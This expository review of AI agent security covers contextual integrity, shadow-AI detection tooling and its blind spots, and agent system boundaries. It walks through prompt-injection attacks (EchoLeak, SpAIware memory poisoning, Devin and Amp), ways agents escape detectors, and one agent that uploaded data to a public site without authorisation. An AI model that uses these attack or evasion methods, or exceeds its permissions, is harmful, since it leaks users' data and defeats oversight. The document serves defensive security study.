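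Even a complete trace may not show which instruction an agent acted on. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), the context of an action at step *t* has six parts:

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *G*)

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the earlier actions and their results, *M*ₜ is the agent's memory, *E*ₜ is the state of the outside systems, *S*ₜ is the set of authenticated sources (such as a logged-in user), and *G* is a map of who may access what. Two runs can produce the same action in different contexts, and under this definition one run may be secure and the other not. In the example, *p* differs between the sessions.

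To apply the definition, a checker must work out which inputs the agent followed, where they came from and what objective the agent was pursuing. The framework represents these steps as "oracle functions", which specify the information a checker needs but don't guarantee that anyone can obtain it perfectly. Obtaining it is difficult because a model can't be relied on to report which sentence in its input led to which action. In session A, instructions to deploy came from both the user and the web page, and the trace would contain both without showing which one the agent acted on.

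### Norms and contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that information about people is subject to the norms of the setting in which they share it, so passing it on can violate privacy even if it was never secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

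*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters of an information flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass. A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the context. The theory concerns personal information, but the same parameters work for the price list. In both sessions the company's agent sends the company's prices to the public, so four of the parameters are the same. The transmission principle is that the prices may go out only after the sales director approves them, and session B violates it.

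A norm of this kind can become a fairly simple check. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) gives each sensitive fact *f* a set of permitted recipients, *A*(*f*), and counts any disclosure to anyone outside the set as a failure. An agent can breach the rule by accident, for instance by putting the reason for a medical appointment in a calendar entry that colleagues can read. It can also breach the rule without stating the fact, by giving enough detail for the recipient to infer it, which a check on the text alone would probably miss.

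Someone still has to supply the norms. Early work on turning the theory into logic took them from legislation, according to *Privacy Conductor*, and later researchers surveyed people about what they considered appropriate. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy. The monitor also has to identify the kind of information involved. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses how bare GPS coordinates can fall outside the theory's norms because they appear to have no meaning. The 40 MB upload raises the same problem for a network sensor, which can't apply a rule about prices to data it can't identify as prices. Contextual integrity covers only flows of information, so norms about deleting a database or paying an invoice have to come from the organisation's own policy.

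### Does authorised access still imply acceptable use?

Tran and colleagues base their case for a new security architecture on this problem. Traditional access control relies on fixed permissions and takes little account of how sensitive the data is, why the agent wants it, what the agent did earlier or who will receive the result. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still retrieve data it doesn't need, share it with the wrong tool or act against the user's wishes. A firewall-style rule that blocks unapproved services doesn't prevent the agent from sharing too much with an approved one. In one of their examples, medical information is appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking.

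Their position paper has no experiment of its own. It cites benchmarks in which agents often leaked private information. These support the claim that agents misuse legitimate access, but they don't show how often this happens in real deployments or how many of the leaks a conventional monitor would have caught. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The agent had legitimate access to the data, and nobody had attacked the agent.

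Even before AI agents, authorised access did not imply acceptable use. A hospital clerk may have permission to open every patient's record but no legitimate reason to read a neighbour's. Siu and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the "confused deputy", a problem computer scientists have discussed since 1988, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority.

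Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app usually has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose permissions to suit them and others can check that choice against the code. An agent's proper permissions depend on the user's request, which isn't known in advance, and deriving a policy from that request is itself a research problem. Authorised access is therefore weaker evidence of acceptable use for a general-purpose agent than for an ordinary app, but Tran and colleagues don't measure how much weaker.

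One proposed solution is a separate checker that weighs the context of each action. The proposal acknowledges that if the checker gets its context from the agent, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to falsify that context.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how ordinary the events in an attack can look. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak, and Itay Ravia explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's email, files and chats for relevant material and passes it to a language model. Copilot as described there is simpler than most agents, since it mainly retrieves and answers, but it combines private and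 outside text in the same way.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. Its instructions were written as if for the employee and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. Its answer caused the employee's browser to send private data to the attacker through a Microsoft service that Copilot's page was allowed to contact. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

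Taken one at a time, these events were routine:

- An outsider emailed an employee.
- The employee asked the assistant a question.
- The assistant read messages and files that the employee had permission to read.
- The browser loaded content from an approved Microsoft address.

A tool that closely inspected the outgoing request might have noticed the private data in it. The employee's intent and the instruction's source would have been more direct evidence, because the employee hadn't asked Copilot to send anything and the instruction came from a stranger's email.

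According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The case shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that any company's monitoring failed to detect one. Aim Labs has also developed protection against this type of attack, so it has a reason to stress how hard detection is.

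### Harm from permitted steps

In a blog post, Simon Willison (2025) attributes the flaw to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal private data from a system that combines all three.

The customer-support agent from the earlier examples has all three. It reads tickets from strangers, looks up private accounts and sends replies. Suppose an attacker writes a ticket that tricks the agent into looking up another customer's account and emailing the attacker the details. A rule that examines one event at a time can't prevent this theft without blocking ticket reading, account lookups or email, all of which the agent needs for its normal work.

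A rule can instead depend on what happened earlier in the session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) represents a run as a graph of events and checks each sensitive action against the events that came before it. But a rule against sending email after reading both a stranger's text and a private account would block every ordinary support reply, because the agent reads both each time it answers a customer. The rule also has to include the norm that account details may go only to the account holder. It can then distinguish the theft from normal work by checking whether the email's recipient owns the account, without inferring anyone's intent.

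Sometimes the steps are spread over several sessions. Siu and colleagues imagine a legal research agent that helps one lawyer on Monday with a case in which a witness's identity is sealed. On Friday, while answering another lawyer's unrelated question, it mentions the witness's name. Nothing in Friday's session looks wrong unless the monitor has a record of where the agent learned the name and who was allowed to have it.

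### Actions that need little context

However, some actions, such as sending a company's passwords to an outsider, are almost always wrong, so a monitor can flag them without knowing much about the task. Bühler and colleagues tested this approach by recording the system calls and network traffic of agents and of every program they started, then applying fixed rules, such as one against reading private keys. A single system call was enough to raise an alert. The rules detected four of five categories of attack hidden in "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that developers give to agents), with no false positives in 50 runs.

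This is good evidence that simple rules deserve a place in monitoring, although 50 harmless runs without an alert would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The reply also weakens some of the claims about context. Siu and colleagues examined 45 actions that attackers request in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and one of the researchers constructed a plausible legitimate reason for every action. But an innocent explanation can be possible without being likely. In their list, moving $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 could be a customer keeping within daily transfer limits for a house deposit, and forwarding a login code outside the company could be for a trusted partner. A bank or an employer would still reasonably want to check such actions.

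These rules still depend on context, but the security team can supply it in advance. To detect a secret leaving the company, a monitor needs a record of which data is secret and which recipients are outsiders, and those facts change little from one task to the next. The team can also list the permitted websites. A monitor using a list that left out public text-sharing sites would have flagged the upload in the OpenAI case.

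The rules become less reliable when secrets change form or when legitimate work requires the forbidden action. One attack that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub contained instructions for an agent to encode an access token in a way that also defeated the site's automatic masking of secrets. A rule against reading credential files would raise an alert in session B, but also in session A and every other deployment. If the security team made an exception for the deployment program, neither session would raise an alert. A rule against sending secrets wouldn't stop session B either, because the upload contains no passwords or keys and goes to the company's own website.

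## Can behaviour alone distinguish an agent from ordinary software?

A security team can apply rules about harmful actions only to agents it knows about, and employees often install agents without telling anyone. This is called "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", the use of software that the IT department never approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Snyk also estimates that security teams know of roughly a third of the AI software their organisations use, although that figure comes from customers of its own discovery product.

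Some agents are easy to find. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left many traces on the computer that Canale and Soulis examined, including a recognisable install path, an editor extension, configuration folders and a history folder with recent changes. Discovery tools can look for such products by name. Microsoft (2026) offers administrators a preview feature that detects seven named agents and can block one of them, OpenClaw.

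But an employee can also write an agent in a few dozen lines of Python. Such an agent has no installer, and in the list of running programs it appears only as "python.exe". The home-made agent in the study left just two traces, a connection to a model provider and a command shell. (An agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud leaves nothing on the computer at all.)

When there is no product name to look for, detection tools can look for behaviour instead, as EDR products already do with unknown malware. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but plenty of ordinary software does the same.

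### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis divide what a monitor can observe about a running program *p* into two parts:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

The first part, *β*, is behaviour: which processes start which others, what happens to files, and the number, timing and size of network connections. The second, *ι*, is identity, meaning any text that names a piece of software or a service, such as a product name, publisher, web address or range of network addresses. The names of generic components such as "cmd.exe", the Windows command shell, count as behaviour because they indicate what a program is doing rather than which product it is.

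If an agent and an ordinary program behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both. It will therefore either miss the agent or raise a false alarm on the ordinary program.

Suppose a script contacts a model provider every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. If its owner replaces the provider's address with that of a public software library and changes nothing else, the script becomes ordinary automation but behaves the same way.

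As Canale and Soulis say, the statement is trivial, since any function gives the same output for the same input. It matters only if some ordinary software behaves almost exactly like an agent. Their main example is "npm install", the command developers use to add JavaScript packages to a project. It downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a command shell. A build runner, which waits for a server to send it jobs and runs the commands in them, is arguably even more like an agent.

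Real agents may also differ from such programs in ways a better detector could use. Models usually send their answers a few tokens at a time, which gives the traffic a distinctive pattern, and an agent tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. Both are behaviour under the definition above, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector based on them. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and leave such a detector to future work. They tested simpler rules, which look only at processes and whether connections are present.

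Even a perfect behavioural detector would not show whether a company has approved an agent, because that depends on which product the agent is and what the company's policy allows. An unapproved coding agent usually does what its user asked, with the user's own permissions, so its behaviour may be harmless.

### Testing the rules

The test bench consisted of short episodes on one Windows laptop, each lasting about half a minute. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times with an administrator's. The main set had 24 episodes:

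- Twelve were synthetic agents. Most kept a connection to a real model provider, contacted it every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. Others used a model server on the same computer, controlled a browser, or worked intermittently.
- Three were AI components that aren't agents on their own, such as an MCP server with no model attached.
- Nine were harmless programs. Three were exact twins of agents in the set, five were ordinary developer tasks such as "npm install", and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI software.

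The table gives the results for four detectors with an ordinary user's permissions. A program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | What it flags | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | A process with the file name of a known AI product | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
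| Interpreter rule | Python, Node.js or similar, with an encrypted web connection and a shell that it started | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any-process rule | Any process with such a connection and a shell that it started | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | A process with evidence of contact with a model, or other signs of AI software | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The signature rule found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". They missed the agent that used a local model, because it had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser, because it started no shell. The interpreter rule also missed a Node.js agent whose program file had been renamed "updater.exe".

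Canale and Soulis point out that the precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the bench contains. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have had one false alarm and a precision of 90%, and the any-process rule would have reached 91%. The rules' results on the laptop's everyday software are better evidence of a practical problem. The any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop. A company using this rule could expect false alarms about both programs on many of its developers' computers.

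A more serious limitation of the bench is that its synthetic agents had no language model. They contacted the providers with an invalid key, were refused, and then sent the shell a fixed command. This kept the tests cheap and safe, but it also removed the streamed answers and pauses that might distinguish a real agent from its twin. The results are therefore evidence against simple rules based on processes and connections, but they do not show whether timing would have helped.

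### Adding the identity of the service

Canale and Soulis's open-source tool, Agent Detector, uses the same behaviour together with the identity of the service at the other end of the connection. For a home-made agent, it works roughly as follows.

1. It lists the running processes and their network connections. Windows records the numerical address of the remote computer, but not its name.
2. It tries to find the name in the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores the addresses of the names it has looked up. If the cache shows that "api.mistral.ai" recently had the address that python.exe is connected to, the detector attributes the connection to the model provider Mistral. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its own service, so the detector can recognise those without the cache.
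3. It checks whether the process has started a shell or an interpreter, either directly or through another process. If so, it reports a probable agent.

The detector relies on a catalogue of 39 AI products and 184 entries for the services that agents contact. It also looks for signs such as the network ports that local models normally use, the command lines typical of MCP servers, and settings that redirect an agent to a different service. It ignores browsers because a person may be using a chatbot.

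Many providers use content-delivery networks, which host unrelated websites at the same addresses. A connection to one of these addresses is therefore weak evidence, and the detector must also find a shell before it reports the process with enough confidence to count as a detection. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice but doesn't block anything. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and is meant to run once an hour.

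Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless programs, including the three twins, and found all 12 agents in most runs, but it found two of them in only three of the five runs. One used OpenAI's service, whose DNS entry sometimes expired before the first scan, less than nine seconds after the agent started. The other was the intermittent agent, which closed its connection between calls. In the five runs with administrator permissions, the detector missed the intermittent agent every time, apparently because the scans happened to run while its connection was closed.

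Canale and Soulis also changed two of the detector's rules after seeing results from the bench. One early version flagged the harmless script with the inherited setting, because it treated the setting as proof of contact with a model. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks, because it searched the DNS cache for the wrong kind of entry. Both corrections seem reasonable, but those five episodes are no longer independent tests. The final version classified the remaining eight agents and eight harmless programs correctly, but with only eight agents, the 95% confidence interval for recall extends down to 63%.

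The perfect recall also depends on a generous definition of success, which counted an agent as found if the detector reported that it was in contact with a model, even without evidence that it was acting on the answers. The intermittent agent was counted only on this basis, and a script that called a model but had no tools received the same report. The detector labelled 10 of the 12 agents "probable agent", the same number that the any-process rule found, so knowing the service mainly reduced false alarms in this test.

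It is less clear how well this would work on software that uses AI without being an agent, because none of the nine harmless programs both contacted a model and started a shell. A company might have a script that sends each invoice to a model to classify and then runs a fixed command to file it. The model never chooses an action, but the detector's rule would probably flag the script as an agent. As more ordinary programs call models, contact with a model provider will become weaker evidence of an agent.

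### When the service is hard to identify

Canale and Soulis ran three further episodes to test cases they expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them.

The first was an agent that reached its model through an undeclared relay, a service that forwards requests under its own web address. The address appeared only in the agent's code and was missing from the catalogue, so the detector could not link it to AI. Both behavioural rules flagged the agent, but they would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way.

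All four detectors missed the second agent, which ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. They also missed the third, which ran inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. The subsystem runs Linux programs on a Windows computer inside a virtual machine, so their processes and connections don't appear in the lists that Windows keeps.

Expiring DNS entries are probably a bigger problem in everyday use, because they affect agents that nobody is trying to hide. In a separate experiment, which Canale and Soulis ran three times, synthetic agents kept connections open to four providers that use content-delivery networks, and the detector scanned them every 15 seconds for six minutes. It identified the service in 168 of 288 scans (58%), and never after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. For OpenAI, identification lasted 55 seconds in one run and ten seconds in another,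 and failed in the third.

Suppose an agent opens one connection to such a provider and keeps it open for an hour. If no other program looks up the provider's name, the detector can identify the service for at most about five of those minutes, so an hourly scan has at most about a one-in-twelve chance of finding it. The chance is higher if the agent reconnects often, because each new connection usually refreshes the entry. When the agents in the experiment closed their connections after each call, the detector identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

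Anthropic's reserved addresses avoid the DNS problem, but a scan can still fall between calls. In a test with an agent that used Anthropic's service intermittently, the detector found the agent in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments. This may be enough for an agent in regular use. If the agent called at the same rate all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). But an agent that an employee uses for ten minutes a day could escape notice for weeks.

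Continuous recording would solve some of these problems. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs activity on Windows, can record each new process, and each connection and DNS lookup along with the process that made it. EDR products collect similar data. A security team could write a rule that raises an alert when a process looks up a model provider and then starts a shell, which could also catch the five-second agent. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but didn't test it. It requires storing and searching far more data, and it still wouldn't recognise a relay missing from the catalogue.

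Any method based on identity needs somebody to keep its catalogue current, just as signature detection needs current descriptions of malware. An earlier version of this catalogue lacked one of Anthropic's published address ranges. It also treated a folder as a trace of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent after another Copilot product had started using the same folder. These problems are manageable when employees aren't trying to hide their agents, which is the situation Canale and Soulis designed the detector for. They don't expect it to work against someone who controls the computer and wants to avoid detection.

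### Evidence from websites and network traffic

Other researchers have tried to recognise agents from outside the computer, often with near-perfect results. But most of them only had to distinguish agents from people or simple bots, which is easier.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a Chrome browser and compared them with simulated bots and with mouse recordings from people solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep bots out). Three of four detectors trained to separate humans from bots classified between 30% and 39% of the agents as human, while the fourth detected every agent. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers identified every agent. Two features were enough to do this: how often the mouse produced events, and how often a click came without the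 pointer first moving to that spot.

The useful signal came from Playwright, the software that passed Claude's actions to the browser. The researchers had expected it to come from agents pausing while the model worked and then acting in bursts. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse does, so the classifiers caught agents even when they replayed recorded human mouse movements. But a simple script that uses Playwright without a model should lack those events too, which would make its behaviour very similar to an agent's. Choudhary and colleagues generated their bots from statistical distributions, so the study doesn't show whether the classifiers could separate agents from real scripts of this kind. The humans and the agents also did different tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

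In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took on the harder task of identifying which agent was visiting a website. They built a site with five interactive tasks and sent it six agents, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as well as human visitors and three conventional web crawlers. Their classifier used each visitor's request timing, encrypted connection setup, headers and behaviour on the page. It identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network settings, but their mouse movements and key presses differed.

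This result doesn't depend on behaviour alone, though, because one of the headers names the visitor's browser, which counts as identity under Canale and Soulis's definition. The comparison also left out scripted browsers, which resemble agents more closely than crawlers do. Accuracy was much lower early in a visit, with an F1 score only a little above 60% after three requests, so a website that tried to turn agents away at once would make many mistakes.

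Encrypted network traffic provides the best evidence so far that richer behavioural features exist. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that identifies an agent from its traffic pattern, without decrypting the traffic. Canale and Soulis report that it achieved an F1 score of 0.866. They also cite a 2026 benchmark in which similar methods identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each model. But distinguishing one AI service from another is a different task from distinguishing an agent from a build runner. A company would also need network sensors and trained classifiers. Even then, it would learn only that an agent was probably present, and would still have to find the program and its user.

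Standard network tools may not detect agents. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) found that two such tools raised no useful alerts on simulated MCP traffic. However, one of them gave both this traffic and simulated malware a score of zero, so the test shows little about agents in particular.

A more informative experiment would record real agents alongside build runners, scripted browsers and programs that call a model in fixed steps, then test whether timing distinguishes the agents from the other programs. Canale and Soulis propose part of this experiment, using real agents on a fixed set of tasks. They also propose a trial on employees' computers to measure false alarms. Hourly records of who is running an agent would gradually become a record of when each person works, so they recommend informing employees before the trial starts and reporting only total counts.

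## Where does an agent's system begin and end?

A security team that finds an agent on a laptop still has to work out what else the agent is using. The system boundary separates the components, data and permissions that belong to a system from those that do not. The program on the laptop is only one component of the agent's system, and other organisations may run most of the rest.

### One request, six crossings

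Suppose an account manager asks an agent on her laptop to find the customers whose contracts end this month and draft a renewal letter to each. The agent sends her request to a model provider. The model returns a call to a contract search tool on an MCP server run by an outside reporting firm, and that server queries the company's cloud database. The agent then passes the list of customers to a helper agent, which writes the letters. The first agent saves a note about how it did the job, and two weeks later it reads the note while working for one of her colleagues.

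| Crossing | Identity used | Who can log it | Missing link to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to agent | Her Windows account | The company | Whether she or the agent opened a file |
| Agent to model provider | The company's access key | The provider | Which employee asked, if staff share the key |
| Agent to MCP server | A token she approved for that server | The reporting firm | Her wording, because the server receives only a tool name and arguments |
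| MCP server to database | The reporting firm's service account, a login for software | The company's database team | The employee and the agent |
| Agent to helper | The helper's own credentials | Whoever runs the helper | Her wording, because the agent has paraphrased it |
| Saved note to later session | The colleague's account | Whoever runs the memory store | Who supplied the information in the note, and for which task |

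The table would look different for other deployments. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, finds that existing methods work well when one organisation controls all the identities, but have gaps when an agent works across organisations. One gap is the step from the MCP server to the database. MCP covers how an agent gets permission to use a server but does not standardise how the server then logs in to other services, so developers often build their own solutions.

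The agent could keep the employee's name attached by giving the server a database token issued to her, which the server would pass on to the database. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) forbid this, partly because the server couldn't tell its clients apart and partly because clients could get around its security checks. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also requires each server to check that the tokens it receives were issued for it. The server therefore needs a different credential for the database, and that credential may not identify the employee.

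Suppose the database team notices that the reporting firm's account read 40,000 customer records at 14:07, when a search for one month's renewals should return about sixty. The team has to ask the firm which client caused the query. If the two sets of logs share no request number, the firm must match them by time. With 200 queries a minute and clocks that may differ by five seconds either way, about 33 queries would fit the time. Even when the firm finds the right query, its records show only that an employee asked for some letters. The text that prompted the wider search is in the agent's trace or the model provider's logs, if anyone kept them.

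*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem for an outside service that an agent attacks. The service has records of the harmful traffic, and the model provider has records of the account behind it, but neither can easily match its records to the other's. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, investigated the same attack separately before connecting their findings. The paper acknowledges that human attackers are just as hard to trace.

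### Acting with someone else's authority

Many agents log in to other services with their user's own credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that every later log then shows the agent's actions as the user's. If the database had recorded the account manager's name against the 40,000 records, the log would not show whether she ran the query herself, the agent decided that a wider search would be useful, or a document contained an instruction to copy the whole table. Giving the agent its own account would show whether she or the agent ran the query, but not why the agent ran it.

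*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to a separation of roles. With an agent, the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The paper therefore argues for checking each tool call against what the user delegated.

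This is a version of the "confused deputy" problem, which takes its name from an incident that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls "nearly true". Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

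Hardy explains that the compiler had both its own authority and that of the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. The user couldn't have given the compiler a capability for the billing file, because the user had no right to write to it.

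In the renewal task, the agent is the deputy, and whoever wrote the malicious document plays the role of the user who named the billing file. That person can't read the customer table, but the agent can, because it has the account manager's authority. Logs would not be enough to establish who was responsible in either case. An entry saying that the compiler wrote to the billing file would be correct but would not show whose request the compiler was carrying out.

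The problem is harder with agents in one respect, because a language model receives all its input as one stream of text, and any part of it may influence the next action. The compiler received the user's chosen file name as a separate piece of data, so its programmers could attach the user's authority to it. The problem also occurs outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance lists confused deputy attacks on MCP servers that act as go-betweens for other services.

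### Changes while the agent works

A complete map of the renewal task might be out of date by the next request, because tools, helper agents, stored memory and code the agent writes can all change what belongs to the system.

**Tools.** The draft Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tools to change over time. When somebody adds, removes or modifies a tool, the server can notify the agent's software, which can then fetch the new list. Not all software does this. A user reports in *MCP*, a post on the Cursor coding agent's forum, that Cursor's command-line version ignores these notices until the session restarts. Two employees using the same server could therefore have different tools at the same moment, and an inventory taken from the server would be wrong for one of them.

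A server's operator can also change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a tool's description, without touching any code on the company's computers. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the examples in a description can lead a model to fill in the wrong arguments, even if it never follows an attacker's explicit instructions. They also describe an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, in which injected text made the agent edit its own settings file. The agent could add an attacker's server to its list of tools, or add malicious commands to the list of those it ran without asking.

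Opening someone else's project can have a similar effect, because many agents read MCP server definitions from files inside a project folder. Canale and Soulis note that their detector misses servers defined this way because it checks only the user's own settings folders. A server running on the employee's computer has all the permissions of her account.

An agent may delegate work to a helper agent, which may have its own instructions, memory and credentials. Ideally, each agent would pass on no more authority than the next one needs. The account manager is allowed to read every contract, her agent needs only this month's, and the helper needs only names and end dates. But if the agent shares its database token with the helper, the helper can read every contract too. South warns that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions at each step.

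Delegation can also remove information from the trace, because in many designs the coordinating agent receives only a summary of the helper's work. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, argues that a record such as "agent X decided" hides whether X made the decision itself or another agent made it on X's behalf. An investigator needs to know who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one carried it out and whose authority it used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same question about an agent that asks another to delete a file.

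Because an agent can store notes in memory, the cause of an action may come days or weeks before the action. In an attack called SpAIware on ChatGPT's Mac app, text in an untrusted document or website caused the app to save malicious instructions in its "Memories" feature. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the app then continuously sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image. An investigator who saw only one of those later conversations would have found the leak but not the text that caused it. OpenAI's fix added a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT contacts.

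Memory can also mix up users. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies an agent that serves many people and keeps their logins in a shared store. The test environment, AppWorld, consists of simulated apps, and the store held the logins of 99 users. For each task, a search added the most relevant notes to the agent's prompt. The study calculates how often this causes harm by multiplying three rates:

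harm rate = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*B* | *E*) × Pr(*S* | *E*, *B*)

Here *E* means that another user's login appears in the prompt, *B* that the agent uses it, and *S* that this changes something in the other user's account. If the three rates were 40%, 25% and 50%, then 5% of tasks would cause harm. The app would record each change under the login owner's name, even though the owner had nothing to do with the task. The agent usually has the user's identity when it saves a login, so developers can keep the owner's name in the note. The agent is supposed to use a stored login only for requests from its owner.

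**Generated code.** An agent may write a script that exports the contract list every Monday and schedule it to run under the employee's account. The script keeps running after the agent stops. It doesn't use a language model, so a detector that looks for contact with a model provider would not flag it, even though an agent created it and nobody may have reviewed it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more dangerous example, in which instructions on a malicious website made the coding agent Devin start a web server that exposed all of Devin's files, open the server to the internet with a tool meant for testing, and send the address to the attacker. Such a server could remain available after the agent finishes its task.

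Canale and Soulis argue that this could make unapproved software grow exponentially, because some of the programs that agents leave behind are themselves agents and can create more. If every hundred such programs produced thirty new ones a month and the company removed twenty, the total would grow by 10% a month and roughly triple in a year. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument about what matters, without measurements. Still, the model suggests that a company needs to search for what agents leave behind as well as for the agents.

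### What the study of 177,436 tools measures

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly the supply of tools is changing. It covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. A security team that had reviewed every public tool in January 2025 would have covered less than 3% of those available in February 2026, though any one company uses only a small selection.

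Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to divide the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 classifications and agreed with 81% of them. Action tools' share of usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

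"Usage" here means downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. These figures rise when somebody installs a server on a new machine, but not when an agent calls a tool that is already installed. They also cover whole servers, and Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If developers install a server with nine action tools and one perception tool 100 times, Stein counts 900 uses of action tools, even if agents only call the perception tool.

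The result is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but it doesn't show that 65% of agents' tool calls change anything. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT servers accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures provide little evidence about agents in other settings, such as a hospital or a sales department.

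Two omissions matter particularly for the system boundary. Downloads don't include remote servers, such as the reporting firm's in the renewal example, and those are the ones that take an agent's data to another organisation. Stein also recorded each server only once, so the study shows how many new tools appeared but not how often existing tools changed after people started using them.

Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A single sign, such as a settings file for a coding agent, was enough for a server to count, so the figure includes servers that people wrote with some help. Still, it shows that coding agents now help build many of the tools that other agents use.

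### A core that outside text can influence

Security engineers normally try to make a system's safety depend on a small, reliable core, called the trusted computing base. It might consist of the processor, the central part of the operating system and the component that checks permissions. Many processors, for example, can mark an area of memory as data only and then never run its contents as a program. The rest of the system can contain mistakes without breaking that rule.

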